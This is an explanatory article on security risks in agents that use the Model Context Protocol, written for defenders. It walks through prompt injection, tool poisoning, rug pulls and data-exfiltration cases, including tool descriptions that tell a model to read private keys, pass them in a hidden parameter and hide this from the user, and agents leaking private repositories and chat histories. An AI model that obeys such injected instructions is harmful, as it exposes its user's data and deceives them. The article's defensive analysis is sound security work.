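# Session hijacking, prompt injection and compromised servers in agents that use the Model Context Protocol

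## What an MCP-connected agent is, and how its risks differ from those of a web application

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, introduced by the AI company Anthropic in November 2024, for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), called it the de facto standard for this purpose, with users in finance, law and software development. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits, the libraries programmers use to build MCP software.

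An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. It reads some text, requests a tool call, reads the result and repeats this until it produces a final reply. A tool may look up the weather or delete a database table. In an ordinary web application, a programmer decides in advance which inputs lead to which actions, whereas an agent's model decides while it runs, based on the text it has been given. Most of the security problems specific to agents arise from this difference.

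### One request, from start to finish

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host is the application the user runs, such as a desktop assistant. It contains the model and its connections to servers. An MCP server is a program, local or remote, that offers tools and data. For each server, the host creates an MCP client, the part of the host that handles that connection. The specification's *Architecture* page (2026) also makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy, obtaining the user's consent and assembling what the model will read.

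The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation on tools, a definition includes a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the parameters the tool accepts. The host then places these definitions in the context, which is all the text the model reads when it decides what to do next. A programmer can ignore a strange sentence in a web API's manual, but a model reads the tool description as part of its prompt. This makes tool poisoning possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in the definition.

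The context now holds the user's question and the descriptions of every available tool. The model uses these to choose the tool `get_weather` and the location "Seattle, WA". The MCP documentation describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and invoke them without the user naming one. The documentation also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it doesn't require this, and developers can build whatever interface they like.

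Next the client sends the server a `tools/call` request containing the tool's name and arguments. The request uses JSON-RPC, a convention for writing a command and its parameters as structured text. Since protocol version 2026-07-28, which removed the protocol's built-in sessions, each request also includes the protocol version and a list of what the client can do. No field records why the model made the call, so the server receives the same message whether the user asked for the call or the model followed an instruction in a web page it had read earlier.

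The server runs the tool and returns a result. The client passes the result to the host, which adds it to the context, and the model reads the whole context again before it answers the user or picks another tool. The documentation recommends that clients also show the model a tool's error messages so that it can correct itself and retry. A server's operator can therefore put text into the model's context through tool descriptions, results and error messages.

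Less information flows in the other direction. The full conversation stays with the host, and MCP's design principles say that one server should not be able to read another's exchanges. That separation covers the connections but not the context, where text from all the servers is combined. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) point out in *Breaking the Protocol* that nothing in the context tracks which server supplied which passage.

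### Two transports, and who holds the credentials

MCP messages travel in one of two standard ways. In the stdio transport, described on the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* page, the client launches the server as a process on the same machine, and the two exchange lines of text through that process's standard input and output. This connection uses no web address or network port. The server usually runs with the same privileges as the user who started the host, so a hostile server may be able to open the user's files without involving the model.

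Streamable HTTP is MCP's standard way to connect a client to a remote server over the web. The server exposes a single web address, the client sends each message there as a separate HTTP POST request, and the server answers with one JSON object or a stream of updates ending in the result. Unlike a stdio server, which typically serves one client, a remote server typically serves many. Its operator must therefore tell users apart and keep their data separate, as web application operators do.

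The two transports handle credentials differently. For a remote server that requires sign-in, the client holds an access token, a credential that lets whoever holds it use a service within stated limits. A separate authorization server issues the token, normally after the user approves the request in a browser. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires the client to attach the token to every HTTP request and the server receiving it to check that the token was meant for that server. Sign-in is optional, so an MCP server open to anyone who can reach it still complies with the protocol. A stdio server skips this procedure and takes its credentials from its environment, for example from variables that the host sets when it starts the process. This rule was set in an earlier revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and remains in the 2026 text.

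Many servers also hold credentials for the services they connect to. A server that gives access to a company's database, for example, needs a password for that database, whatever credential the client presents. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body whose contributors include Google, Anthropic, IBM and NVIDIA, warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) that servers holding the tokens, keys and passwords of several services become high-value targets.

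The model needs none of these secrets. The client adds the access token after the model has chosen a call, and the server uses its own keys after that. This makes it harder to get the model to reveal a token, but it does not prevent misuse of the access that the token provides. If hostile text causes the model to request a deletion, the client attaches a valid token to that request as it would to any other.

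The one partial exception is the state handle. In version 2026-07-28, a server that keeps a shopping basket or an open browser for the user can give it a handle, an identifier that the model copies from one call into the next. If the server has no sign-in, anyone who obtains the handle can use that basket or browser.

### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The term dates from 2022. In a typical example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job description, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and has only written a document that the system will read.

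The attack works because a language model never separates the text whose instructions it may follow from the text it may only read. The developer's rules, the user's question, the tool descriptions and the contents of the CV all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens (short fragments of text, unrelated to access tokens). Hosts label the parts, and developers train models to give some labels more weight than others. But the labels are themselves tokens, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the wrong passage.

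David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, used this to warn security professionals about a mistake many people with web security experience make: they assume that prompt injection resembles SQL injection and expect a similar fix to arrive. The centre published the warning, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025.

Applications use a language called SQL to query databases. A carelessly written application builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL. If the input contains the punctuation that closes a quoted value, the database treats whatever follows as part of the command, and the visitor may be able to read or alter the entire database.

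Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The application sends the command with a placeholder for the input, and sends the input separately. The database parses the command without the input, then treats the input only as a value. The input cannot change the command, whatever characters it contains, so the developer does not have to guess what an attacker might type.

That cure works because SQL has a formal grammar that separates commands from values, and because the database can determine what a command means without reading the value. A model has neither property. Agents are also harder to protect because their users often want data to steer them. Someone who asks an agent to read a bug report and fix the bug wants the report to determine which files the agent edits. An attacker who writes a misleading report exploits this dependence, which the agent needs to do the task.

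The structure of MCP messages helps only a little against prompt injection. A server can publish a schema for its results, and the client can reject any result that doesn't match it. This makes it almost impossible for an attacker to insert instructions in a field that must hold a number or one of a few fixed values, but a field that holds the body of an email can contain any text, including an attacker's instructions.

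David C concludes that it is "very possible" that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection the way they can mitigate SQL injection. Detecting attacks, training models to prioritize instructions and marking untrusted passages can all make a successful attack less likely. Lists of forbidden phrases work less well because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The designer should assume that this will sometimes happen and use ordinary code, outside the model, to restrict what the system can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

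David C argues from how the model works and offers no measurements of how often attacks succeed. The argument also covers only the model itself. The surrounding code could still enforce a boundary that the model cannot, and David C would put most of the effort there. The history of SQL injection shows why the problem is urgent. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and fell only after years of breaches had led to safer defaults. Developers are now building language models into most kinds of application, and they have no equivalent default to adopt.

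### Four web flaws and their agent counterparts

Like SQL injection, the four familiar attacks below have counterparts in MCP-connected agents, and each counterpart differs from the original in a way that affects the defence.

| Flaw in a web application | Counterpart in an MCP-connected agent | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen session: an attacker presents a user's session cookie and acts as that user | Theft of a session ID (protocol versions up to 2025-11-25) or of a state handle (2026-07-28) | The thief may also be able to plant text that the agent will read. A state handle passes through the model's context, where a cookie never goes |
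| Injection: a database or command shell runs an attacker's input as code | Prompt injection: the model follows an attacker's text as an instruction | The attack uses ordinary language, and no equivalent of the parameterised query exists |
| Malicious dependency: a software package contains hostile code | A malicious or compromised MCP server | A server can do harm through its descriptions and results alone, without running any code on the user's machine |
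| Confused deputy: a program uses its authority for someone who lacks it | The model calls a tool with the user's credentials because a third party's text told it to | The call carries a valid token and valid arguments. The server has nothing to check that would reveal whose idea the call was |

Writers on MCP use "confused deputy", the term in the last row, for two different problems. The Model Context Protocol's own security guidance applies it to a flaw in proxy servers, which sit between MCP clients and another company's service. If the proxy presents the same identity to that service for all its clients, the service may skip the approval screen because a user consented earlier, which lets an attacker collect the resulting authorization code. Asking for consent separately for each client fixes this flaw. David C applies the term to the model itself, in which case designers can only limit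 the damage.

### Old flaws and new ones

Security organisations differ on how far existing practice covers these risks. The NSA accepts that authentication, authorization and input validation remain necessary, but holds that agents bring "novel and systemic risks" which established defences do not adequately address. For example, agents can call new tools while they are running, one agent may accept another's output without verifying it, and a context that lasts a long time or spans several tasks can leak information from one task to another. The NSA argues that these risks arise from the way the parts interact, so fixing any single interface leaves the other risks in place. It also notes that an agent may interpret the same request differently depending on what it read earlier, which lets an attacker influence in advance how the agent will interpret a later request. The NSA was writing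 about version 2025-11-25 of the protocol, so its remarks on hijacked sessions concern a mechanism that the July 2026 version dropped, but its general argument does not depend on those remarks.

Much of the evidence in the NSA's document, however, concerns more familiar weaknesses. The agency says many MCP implementations omit authentication entirely. It also cites CVE-2025-49596, a flaw in MCP Inspector, a program developers use to test their servers. The program accepted unverified input, which let attackers run arbitrary code. A new release fixed the flaw. The NSA concludes that well-known weaknesses return when builders of AI tools neglect basic security. It adds that organisations can implement most of its recommendations with standard tools such as proxies, firewalls and sandboxes.

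PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, training material from the company that makes the web-testing program Burp Suite, makes the plainest case that the risks of MCP are much like those of web applications. It treats an MCP server as a web API, which accepts requests from anyone who can send them, whether or not a model is involved, and is open to the same flaws as any other API. PortSwigger regards some problems as specific to the protocol, but web developers have long made the same mistakes. A server may hide a tool from certain users without refusing their calls to it, or may accept a session ID as proof of who the user is.

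The Coalition for Secure AI tried to sort the threats. Its taxonomy of January 2026, based on the June and November 2025 versions of the protocol, lists 34 of them:

- Seven are specific to MCP. Tool poisoning is one, and another is the "shadow" server that someone runs without the organisation's knowledge.
- Eight are known threats that MCP amplifies or that take a different form there. These include prompt injection, the confused deputy and approval fatigue, in which users faced with constant requests for permission stop reading them.
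- Nineteen are conventional, among them session hijacking, command injection and compromise of the software supply chain.

More than half of the listed threats are therefore old. That count is a poor guide to where the danger lies, because the coalition does not weight threats by frequency or harm, and some of its placements are debatable. It classes look-alike package names as an MCP-specific threat, although attackers have used them against software registries for years. It also separates prompt injection from the poisoning of documents that a server retrieves, although both exploit the same weakness in the model. The coalition's reason for treating MCP separately is easier to defend than its tallies. Existing methods of threat analysis assume that components follow predefined logic, whereas MCP puts a language model at the centre of security-critical decisions.

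Two of its three opening examples are conventional failures of access control that affected live services. In May 2025 a failure to isolate customers in Asana's MCP server mixed data between organisations and affected up to 1,000 of them. A flaw in a WordPress plugin with MCP support let attackers raise their own privileges and left more than 100,000 sites exposed. The third example is a demonstration in which researchers showed that text in a customer-support ticket could lead a coding agent to reveal private tables from a Supabase database. That attack needed a model to read the ticket, but it also needed a server with far more access than the task required, and restricting access is among the oldest defences. Three examples are too few to show what proportion of flaws are conventional, and neither the coalition nor the NSA gives a count of reported flaws by type.

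Maloyan and Namiot accept that the published MCP vulnerabilities they cite are bugs in particular programs, but argue that the deeper weaknesses are in the protocol itself. To test this, they ran 847 attack scenarios, using the same tools and hostile text with MCP as with direct function calls. Attacks reached the attacker's goal 26.4% of the time with direct calls and 52.8% of the time through MCP. For attacks that spread from one server to another, the rate rose from 19.7% to 61.3%.

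These results need caution because the models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) and the version of the protocol date from 2024. The most successful type of attack, at 67.2%, used sampling, a feature that lets a server ask the host's model to complete a prompt. The July 2026 release of the protocol deprecated sampling. The increase is also hard to attribute to MCP itself. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the protocol does not dictate how an application manages the context it receives, so the hosts in the experiment may have contributed as much to the result as the standard did. In the baseline, about a quarter of the attacks succeeded without MCP, and that part of the risk comes with any agent that uses tools.

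Old and new flaws can also combine. According to the coalition, developers wrongly assume that input is safe once it has passed through a language model, so they leave out checks they would apply to a web form. An attacker can place text in a document, the model can copy part of it into a tool's arguments, and a server with an ordinary command-injection flaw can then execute it. Validating the arguments prevents the command from running, but the attacker's text still influences the model, which may do damage with a different tool.

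Testers can tell which kind of flaw they have found by trying the attack without the model. PortSwigger teaches testers to send requests directly to an MCP server. If the attack still works, the flaw is in the server's code and a conventional fix should close it. The Supabase attack would not work without a model, because a hostile support ticket in the database does no harm until a model reads it.

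## Finding the tool combinations an attacker could use

When an attack works only through the model, as the Supabase one did, each tool may be working as its developer intended. The danger comes from the combination of tools the agent has. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) named the combination that lets an attacker steal data. An agent has the trifecta when it can read private data, takes in text that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. The attacker uses that text to instruct the model to collect the data and send it out.

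Willison lists more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which this kind of theft had turned up since 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. But a vendor can do that only for a product it designed, not for an agent whose user has connected a mail server from one developer and a web reader from another, as MCP encourages. Willison also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because that rate is too low by the standards of web security, and advises users to avoid the combination altogether.

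Reviewing each tool by itself will miss dangerous combinations. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) gave the example of `search_emails`, a tool whose safety depends on what else the agent can do. The project concluded that risk belongs to the whole session, not to any single server. A session here means one run of the agent with all its tools, not the protocol's old sessions.

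### Listing and labelling the tools

Finding dangerous combinations starts with a list of every tool each agent can call. The NSA recommends an inventory of all deployed MCP agents and tools, with their versions, patch history and known flaws. The list should also include the account each server acts under, because that account's permissions determine what the server's tools can access. It should include the host's built-in tools too, since a coding assistant that edits files has a file-writing tool even if no one has connected a server for it.

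Software can draft the list. Agent Scan, a program from the security company Snyk, searches a machine for the configuration files of common hosts, connects to the servers listed in them and retrieves their tool descriptions. It has to start a local server before scanning it, which means running whatever command the configuration file contains, so Snyk advises scanning unfamiliar configurations inside a sandbox or on a disposable machine. The scanner also sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis, which some organisations will not want. Developers who have an agent's source code can use the method in *AgentFlow* (2026), which analyses the code to list each agent's prompts, models, tools and memory.

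Each tool then gets one or more of four labels.

| Label | Question to ask | Cases that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads untrusted content | Could an outsider have written any of the text this tool returns? | Mailboxes and calendars, since strangers can send messages and invitations |
| Reads private data | Could it return something the user would not publish? | Configuration files that hold keys; chat histories |
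| Outbound tool | Can it send information outside the user's control? | A web-page reader, because the address it requests can carry data |
| Changes something | Can it alter or delete anything, or run a program? | Tools that save a result to a file name the model chooses |

A tool that runs arbitrary commands gets all four.

MCP has its own tool labels, but they cover different properties. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach hints about whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with an "open world" of outside parties. No hint marks private data, and the open-world hint does not distinguish between receiving text from outside and sending text out. By default, a tool without hints is treated as able to make destructive changes and reach outsiders, though Model Context Protocol maintainers admit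 that clients vary in how strictly they follow this default. A hostile server can also mark a tool that deletes data as read-only. In March 2026, five proposals for new labels or related features were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI for marking trust and sensitivity.

A language model can do most of the labelling. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used one to classify 12,230 tools from 1,360 public MCP servers. The model used the tools' descriptions to label which ones could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. It found 98.0% of the labels that applied according to the majority verdict of three human reviewers, and 85.5% of the labels it assigned were correct, or 81.1% for tools that send data out. Most of its errors were therefore false alarms, which a person can remove, and checking took an average of 21 seconds per tool. The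 reviewers saw the model's reasoning before they decided, which may have biased them towards its answers.

Descriptions overstate what tools can do in practice. Zhao and colleagues flagged 5,666 tools from their descriptions, but only 1,062 showed a risky capability when run in a real host. Part of that gap came from trouble running the servers. About 30% needed accounts that were hard to obtain, and others needed expensive set-ups or failed to run. The 1,062 is therefore best read as a minimum, and when labelling the tools in one's own agent, it makes sense to keep a label until a test in that installation rules it out.

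### Counting the theft paths

Suppose an office assistant has nine tools, and give each only one label for now.

| Label | Tools |
|---|---|
| Reads untrusted content (3) | Web-page reader, public bug-report reader, product-review reader |
| Reads private data (4) | Mailbox reader, local file reader, customer database query, payroll query |
| Outbound (2) | Email sender, public comment poster |

A complete theft path uses one tool from each row, so there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 paths. Removing the comment poster leaves 3 × 4 × 1 = 12, while removing an untrusted reader leaves 16 and removing a private reader leaves 18. Removing a tool from the row with the fewest tools therefore eliminates the most paths.

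Cutting the paths from 24 to 12 does not halve the danger, however, because an attacker needs only one, and all three untrusted sources can still lead to all four private ones. The big gain comes from removing every tool in a group. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, using agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when needed. Their agent had one skill for reading an Outlook inbox and another for sending email. The inbox held confidential contract amounts from a finance chief and a phishing message that asked for audit-related mail. When the user told the agent to check the mail and "handle what's needed", it sent the amounts to the attacker. When the researchers uninstalled the sending skill and repeated the request, the agent did not send the data.

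Splitting the agent can bring the count to zero without giving up any tools. One agent gets the three untrusted readers, another gets the four private readers, and the two exchange nothing. The first then has no private data to steal and the second never reads the attacker's text, so neither has a complete path, wherever the outbound tools go. The NSA's advice to group tools by the sensitivity of their data points the same way. But the condition is strict: a shared folder, a common memory or a user who pastes one agent's summary into the other reconnects them. The split also costs something, since neither agent can now use a customer's records to answer that customer's public bug report. (Enforcing the separation while an agent runs is a matter for the section on limiting a misled agent.)

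The number of paths rises when tools can have several labels. The mailbox reader also reads untrusted content, because strangers can write to a mailbox, and the web-page reader is also an outbound tool. If one tool can fill two roles in the same path, the same nine tools give 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 paths. Splitting the tools between two agents also takes more care. If the email sender and comment poster are on the private side, 1 × 4 × 2 = 8 paths reappear, because the mailbox can bring in hostile text. Moving those two tools to the other agent brings the count back to zero.

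The count also covers only theft. An attacker who wants to destroy files needs an untrusted reader and a tool that changes something, so adding one deletion tool to the original nine would create three damage paths that the trifecta does not describe. The count also leaves out private data already in the context, such as a contract the user pasted in, which an attacker could steal without a private reader.

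Finally, the paths counted by multiplication are not equally usable. Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three real MCP tools and ran each ten times in Cursor, a coding application, with automatic execution switched on. Nine chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. A chain that read a web page, opened a local file and sent a Gmail message worked eight times. Another, which combined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a tool for naming folders in a music collection, never worked, which the researchers attributed to how loosely related the three tools were.

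The choice of model mattered too. In a further test of the Gmail chain across five hosts, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked in most. Even so, a model's resistance to one set of prompts is a poor reason to remove a path from the inventory. Li and colleagues later attacked 612 chains of skills and succeeded with 77.0% of them on GPT-5.5 and 75.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged over three agent frameworks with up to two tries each. The two studies used different attacks, so they do not show that models got worse.

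### The GitHub server: one account for public and private work

A single server can supply all three parts of the trifecta, as in the attack described in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) by the security company Invariant Labs. GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. The company's researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one for a Pacman game. They then filed an issue on the public repository and included instructions for any agent that read the issue.

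The user in the demonstration asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the hostile one, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository. The leaked material included the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop monitoring what the agent does.

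The attack was possible because the user had, as the NSA describes it, given the server blanket access to act on their behalf across public and private repositories. The server's code had no bug, and Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching it. Invariant Labs recommended giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also published a rule for its own monitoring product that allows one repository per session. The rule compares the repositories named in successive calls and blocks the second call if they differ. This would have stopped the agent from moving from the public game to the private projects, but it would not stop an agent with a local file reader from copying a file into the public repository.

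GitHub later added controls to the server for different parts of the path. In August 2025 GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls to public repositories for exposed secrets, such as credentials, and blocking those it detected. This filter would probably have let the demonstration's data through, since a salary is not a credential. In December GitHub (2025) introduced lockdown mode, which withholds issues and comments in public repositories if they were written by people who lack permission to change the code. The server also began stripping invisible characters and hidden markup by default, but this does not remove instructions written in plain view.

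The December release also let operators load individual tools. Before that, someone who needed only to read files and pull requests had to load two groups containing 27 tools. A separate read-only mode removes the tools that write to GitHub, including the one used to send the data out, but only about 17% of users enable it, according to the Model Context Protocol project.

Lockdown mode would have hidden the hostile issue, but GitHub's documentation recommends turning it off for work that depends on strangers' text, such as sorting incoming issues or detecting spam. Agents that do this work still read untrusted text, so they need the attack path broken at another point. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) also reports a past flaw in lockdown mode that made a server shared by several people over HTTP run everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials.

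### The Git server: three flaws and a second server

The second case did involve faulty code, but its worst outcome still depended on a combination. Git is the program developers use to record versions of their files, and Anthropic maintains an MCP server for it as a reference implementation, an example for other developers to copy. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws that an attacker could exploit through prompt injection:

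- An operator could start the server with a setting that restricted it to one repository, but the server never checked later calls against that setting. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) records this flaw.
- The tool for creating repositories accepted any folder the server could reach, including one that held login keys. Other Git tools could then read the folder's files into the model's context. This is the flaw in NVD's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.
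- Two tools passed the model's arguments straight to Git's command line, where a value that looks like an option acts as one. As NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* explains, an attacker could use this to overwrite files.

An attacker could read and destroy files using the Git server alone. Cyata, a company that secures AI agents, notes that the flaws gave no direct way to send out what the model had read, so theft would have required another tool that could send data out. Running the attacker's code required a separate tool that could write files.

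Git can run a command on files when it stages them for a commit, and it takes that command from settings stored with the repository. The Git server could create a repository and stage files, but it could not write those settings. Anthropic's Filesystem server could write them, although it had no way to run commands itself. Hostile text could therefore lead an agent connected to both servers to run an attacker's command. Many coding applications also write files without any MCP server, so connecting the Git server alone could be enough for the attack.

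Cyata's chief executive, Shahar Tal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the flaws "work out of the box". That is fair for reading and overwriting files, but code execution also required a second, common capability.

The repairs took almost six months. Cyata reported the unchecked folders on June 24, 2025, and the report was classed as merely informative the next day. Anthropic reopened it in July, after a second report showed code execution. The second report also contained the newly discovered argument flaw, so the combination may not have been the only reason for reopening the first. The developers removed the repository-creating tool in version 2025.9.25, since the server only needs to work on existing repositories. Version 2025.12.18 made the server check that each requested folder is inside the permitted repository and reject arguments that resemble command-line options.

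Some advisories give 2025.12.17 as the version with the last two fixes, but neither version is now recent enough. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists another flaw, which let the server include files from outside the repository, and gives 2026.1.14 as the version that fixes it.

Updating does not settle which servers should run together, and Cyata recommends auditing that separately. The published fixes restrict what the Git server accepts, but Git still takes commands from a repository's settings. It is therefore sensible to keep file-writing tools out of the hidden `.git` folder, where those settings are stored.

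### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs used an automated search to find the GitHub attack. Two months later, Invariant Labs, by then Snyk's research division, released a preview of the method under the name toxic flow analysis. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that would break security even if every tool in it is legitimate. According to Invariant Labs (2025), the analysis first builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent could use its tools. It marks each tool with properties such as how trustworthy its content is, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. Then it looks for sequences that would cause a security violation and scores them. The analysis can use tool descriptions before an agent is deployed, and can also use records of what the agent does once it is running.

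This search is worth automating because an agent may use any subset of its tools. Nine tools have 2⁹ = 512 subsets, and 30 have more than a billion. Labels make the search manageable because the program only has to look for dangerous patterns. Snyk's scanner reports two of them, data leaks and destructive actions, which correspond to the theft and damage paths above. A scanner with labels this broad could easily miss the Git attack, because the labels would mark both servers as able to change something without showing that one could write a command and the other could cause it to run.

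The results also depend on the accuracy of the labels, which a scanner derives from descriptions that the server's own developer writes. Those descriptions may be poisoned, as in a demonstration that exposed WhatsApp messages through a second, trusted server. Invariant Labs published no error rates with its announcement.

Li and colleagues provide the best available estimate of how well label matching works, though they tested skills rather than MCP tools. They took 1,062 popular skills from the ClawHub marketplace, all of which had passed its security review. They paired every skill that had a risky source label with every skill that had a matching destination label, which produced 829,462 pairs. They then attacked a random sample of 500 pairs on three agent frameworks, and 16.5% of the attacks worked.

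Their own method, KnotScryer, also requires that the agent can see the first skill's output and supply the second skill's input, and that the two kinds of data are compatible. It found 612 chains among 13,598 skills, and 85.6% of attacks on them worked with the same model. In 84 of those chains, a Cisco scanner that examines one skill at a time had rated every skill safe. Most of the others included at least one skill the scanner had flagged, but such a flag does not show where the data could go next.

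KnotScryer has a higher success rate but finds few chains, returning only 13 on the 1,062 popular skills. Even at the 1.6% success rate in the sample from label matching's worst framework, roughly 13,000 of the 829,462 pairs would work, so KnotScryer must have missed nearly all of them. Li and colleagues do not claim to find every exploitable chain, and they exclude skills that pass data through shared files or environment variables, where the agent never handles it.

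*AgentFlow* applies a similar filter to an agent's source code. It checks whether text from a prompt can reach the agent, whether the agent can call a sensitive tool, and whether what the agent has read can end up in that tool's arguments. The last check would rule out a notification tool whose recipient and wording the developer has fixed, whereas label matching would report it as a way to send data out. But *AgentFlow* needs the program's code, so it is of little use to someone who has connected other people's servers to a desktop assistant.

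That user is safer using a long list of matched labels to decide which tools to keep apart, because missing a path can mean losing the data, while a false alarm is only a minor inconvenience. The stricter methods are better for choosing which paths to test first.

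## Vetting servers and their tool descriptions

The theft paths counted so far all began with a tool that reads an outsider's text. A hostile server can start a theft without such a tool, because its own tool descriptions enter the context once the host connects to it and loads them. Removing the office assistant's three tools that read untrusted text would therefore no longer prevent theft. Someone has to vet both the server's code and the text it supplies before connecting it.

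### Instructions inside a tool definition

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 1, 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" and demonstrated the attack with a server whose only tool added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read two files on the user's machine, pass their contents in an extra parameter called `sidenote`, and fill its reply with an explanation of arithmetic without mentioning the files. One file held the settings of Cursor, the host used in the test, including credentials for other MCP servers. The other was a private key for logging in to remote computers. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read both files and sent their contents to the server.

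The model fills in the extra parameter like any other argument, and the host sends the data it contains to the attacker. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed a simplified summary, and even the expanded view left out the key.

An attacker can put instructions in a tool's name, annotations or parameter descriptions, as well as in its main description. The model reads the parameter descriptions when it fills in the arguments. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) read the code of eleven frameworks for building agents and found that all eleven passed tool descriptions to the model without checking them.

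### Redirecting another server's tools

The addition tool had to run for the theft to work. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that sent email and to a hostile one that again offered only addition. The hostile tool's description included a rule that the trusted server's tool must send all emails to a certain address, supposedly to avoid a technical problem. The agent sent the user's emails to the attacker even when the user had named a different recipient. It never called the hostile tool, so a user reading the log would have seen only calls to the trusted server.

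Because all the servers share one context, a rule about email has the same standing whichever server supplied it.

Name collisions are a related problem. If two servers both offer a tool called `read_file`, the host has to decide which definition the model sees and which server receives the call. Pydantic AI refuses to register the duplicate, while some other frameworks fail or silently drop one of the two. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, 14 of the 45 attack scenarios reused a legitimate tool's name, and Pydantic AI blocked them before the model saw anything. Its attack success rate, the share of test attacks that reached the attacker's goal, was 16.6%, against 23% to 26% for most frameworks. Excluding the 250 tests it blocked this way, its rate was 25.0%, so its advantage came entirely from refusing duplicates.

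A host can also prevent collisions by adding the server's name to each tool's name. This doesn't prevent redirection, because a hostile description can refer to a tool by its longer name.

### WhatsApp: a description that changed after approval

Some hosts show users a tool's description when they first approve the tool. An attacker can get past this check by supplying a harmless description for approval and replacing it later, which security researchers call a rug pull.

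Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), published six days after the first notice, combined a rug pull with redirection. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to their own server, which offered a random fact of the day. At installation, the fact tool had a harmless one-line description. The second time the server started, it supplied a new description with instructions to send outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the user's earlier messages in the text. Cursor did not tell the user that the description had changed.

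The agent leaked the chat history in its context. The data left through WhatsApp itself, so the hostile server never had to receive it. Nobody had to call the fact tool either. Sandboxing the hostile server would not have helped, because its code did nothing harmful. WhatsApp's encryption did not help, since the agent reads messages after decryption.

Cursor asked the user to approve the outgoing message, but the dialog showed the recipient only as a phone number, which few people would check, and the message seemed to say only "Hi". The stolen text came after a long run of spaces and was visible only if the user scrolled right. Invariant Labs reported no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

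A server can also change its tools while it is connected. MCP lets servers notify clients that their tool list has changed, and the newsletter author kayssel points out in *MCP Security* that a client may then fetch the new definitions without asking the user to approve them again. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's release announcement, clients receive these notices only if they opt in, starting with version 2026-07-28. This does little for security, because any client that requests the list again will get whatever the server now supplies. The WhatsApp server, for example, changed its description at a restart.

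### Sampling

Sampling gives a hostile server another way to send text to the model, because the server writes the prompt that the host's model completes. Sampling was the most successful attack route in Maloyan and Namiot's experiment.

The July 2026 release changed how servers request sampling. In earlier versions, the server sent the client a separate request. In version 2026-07-28, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the server answers a call with a result marked as needing more input, and the client repeats the call with the model's answer attached. A host can therefore connect each sampling request to the call that led to it, but the server still writes the prompt.

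Sampling is deprecated and new software should not adopt it, though it will keep working until July 2027 at the earliest. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, says servers should call a model provider directly instead. This prevents the attacker from reaching the user's model, but the user has no control over which provider receives the data the server sends.

Hosts that don't need sampling can leave it out of the capabilities they send with each request, and refuse any sampling request that arrives anyway. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* explains that the official Python SDK now gives a warning for each use of sampling, which makes remaining uses fairly easy for developers to find.

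### postmark-mcp: theft in the code

A server can also steal data without misleading the model. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Postmark, a service for sending email, had its own MCP server on GitHub. Someone copied its code and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, added one line that blind-copied every email to an address at a domain linked to the package's developer. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its MCP server on npm.

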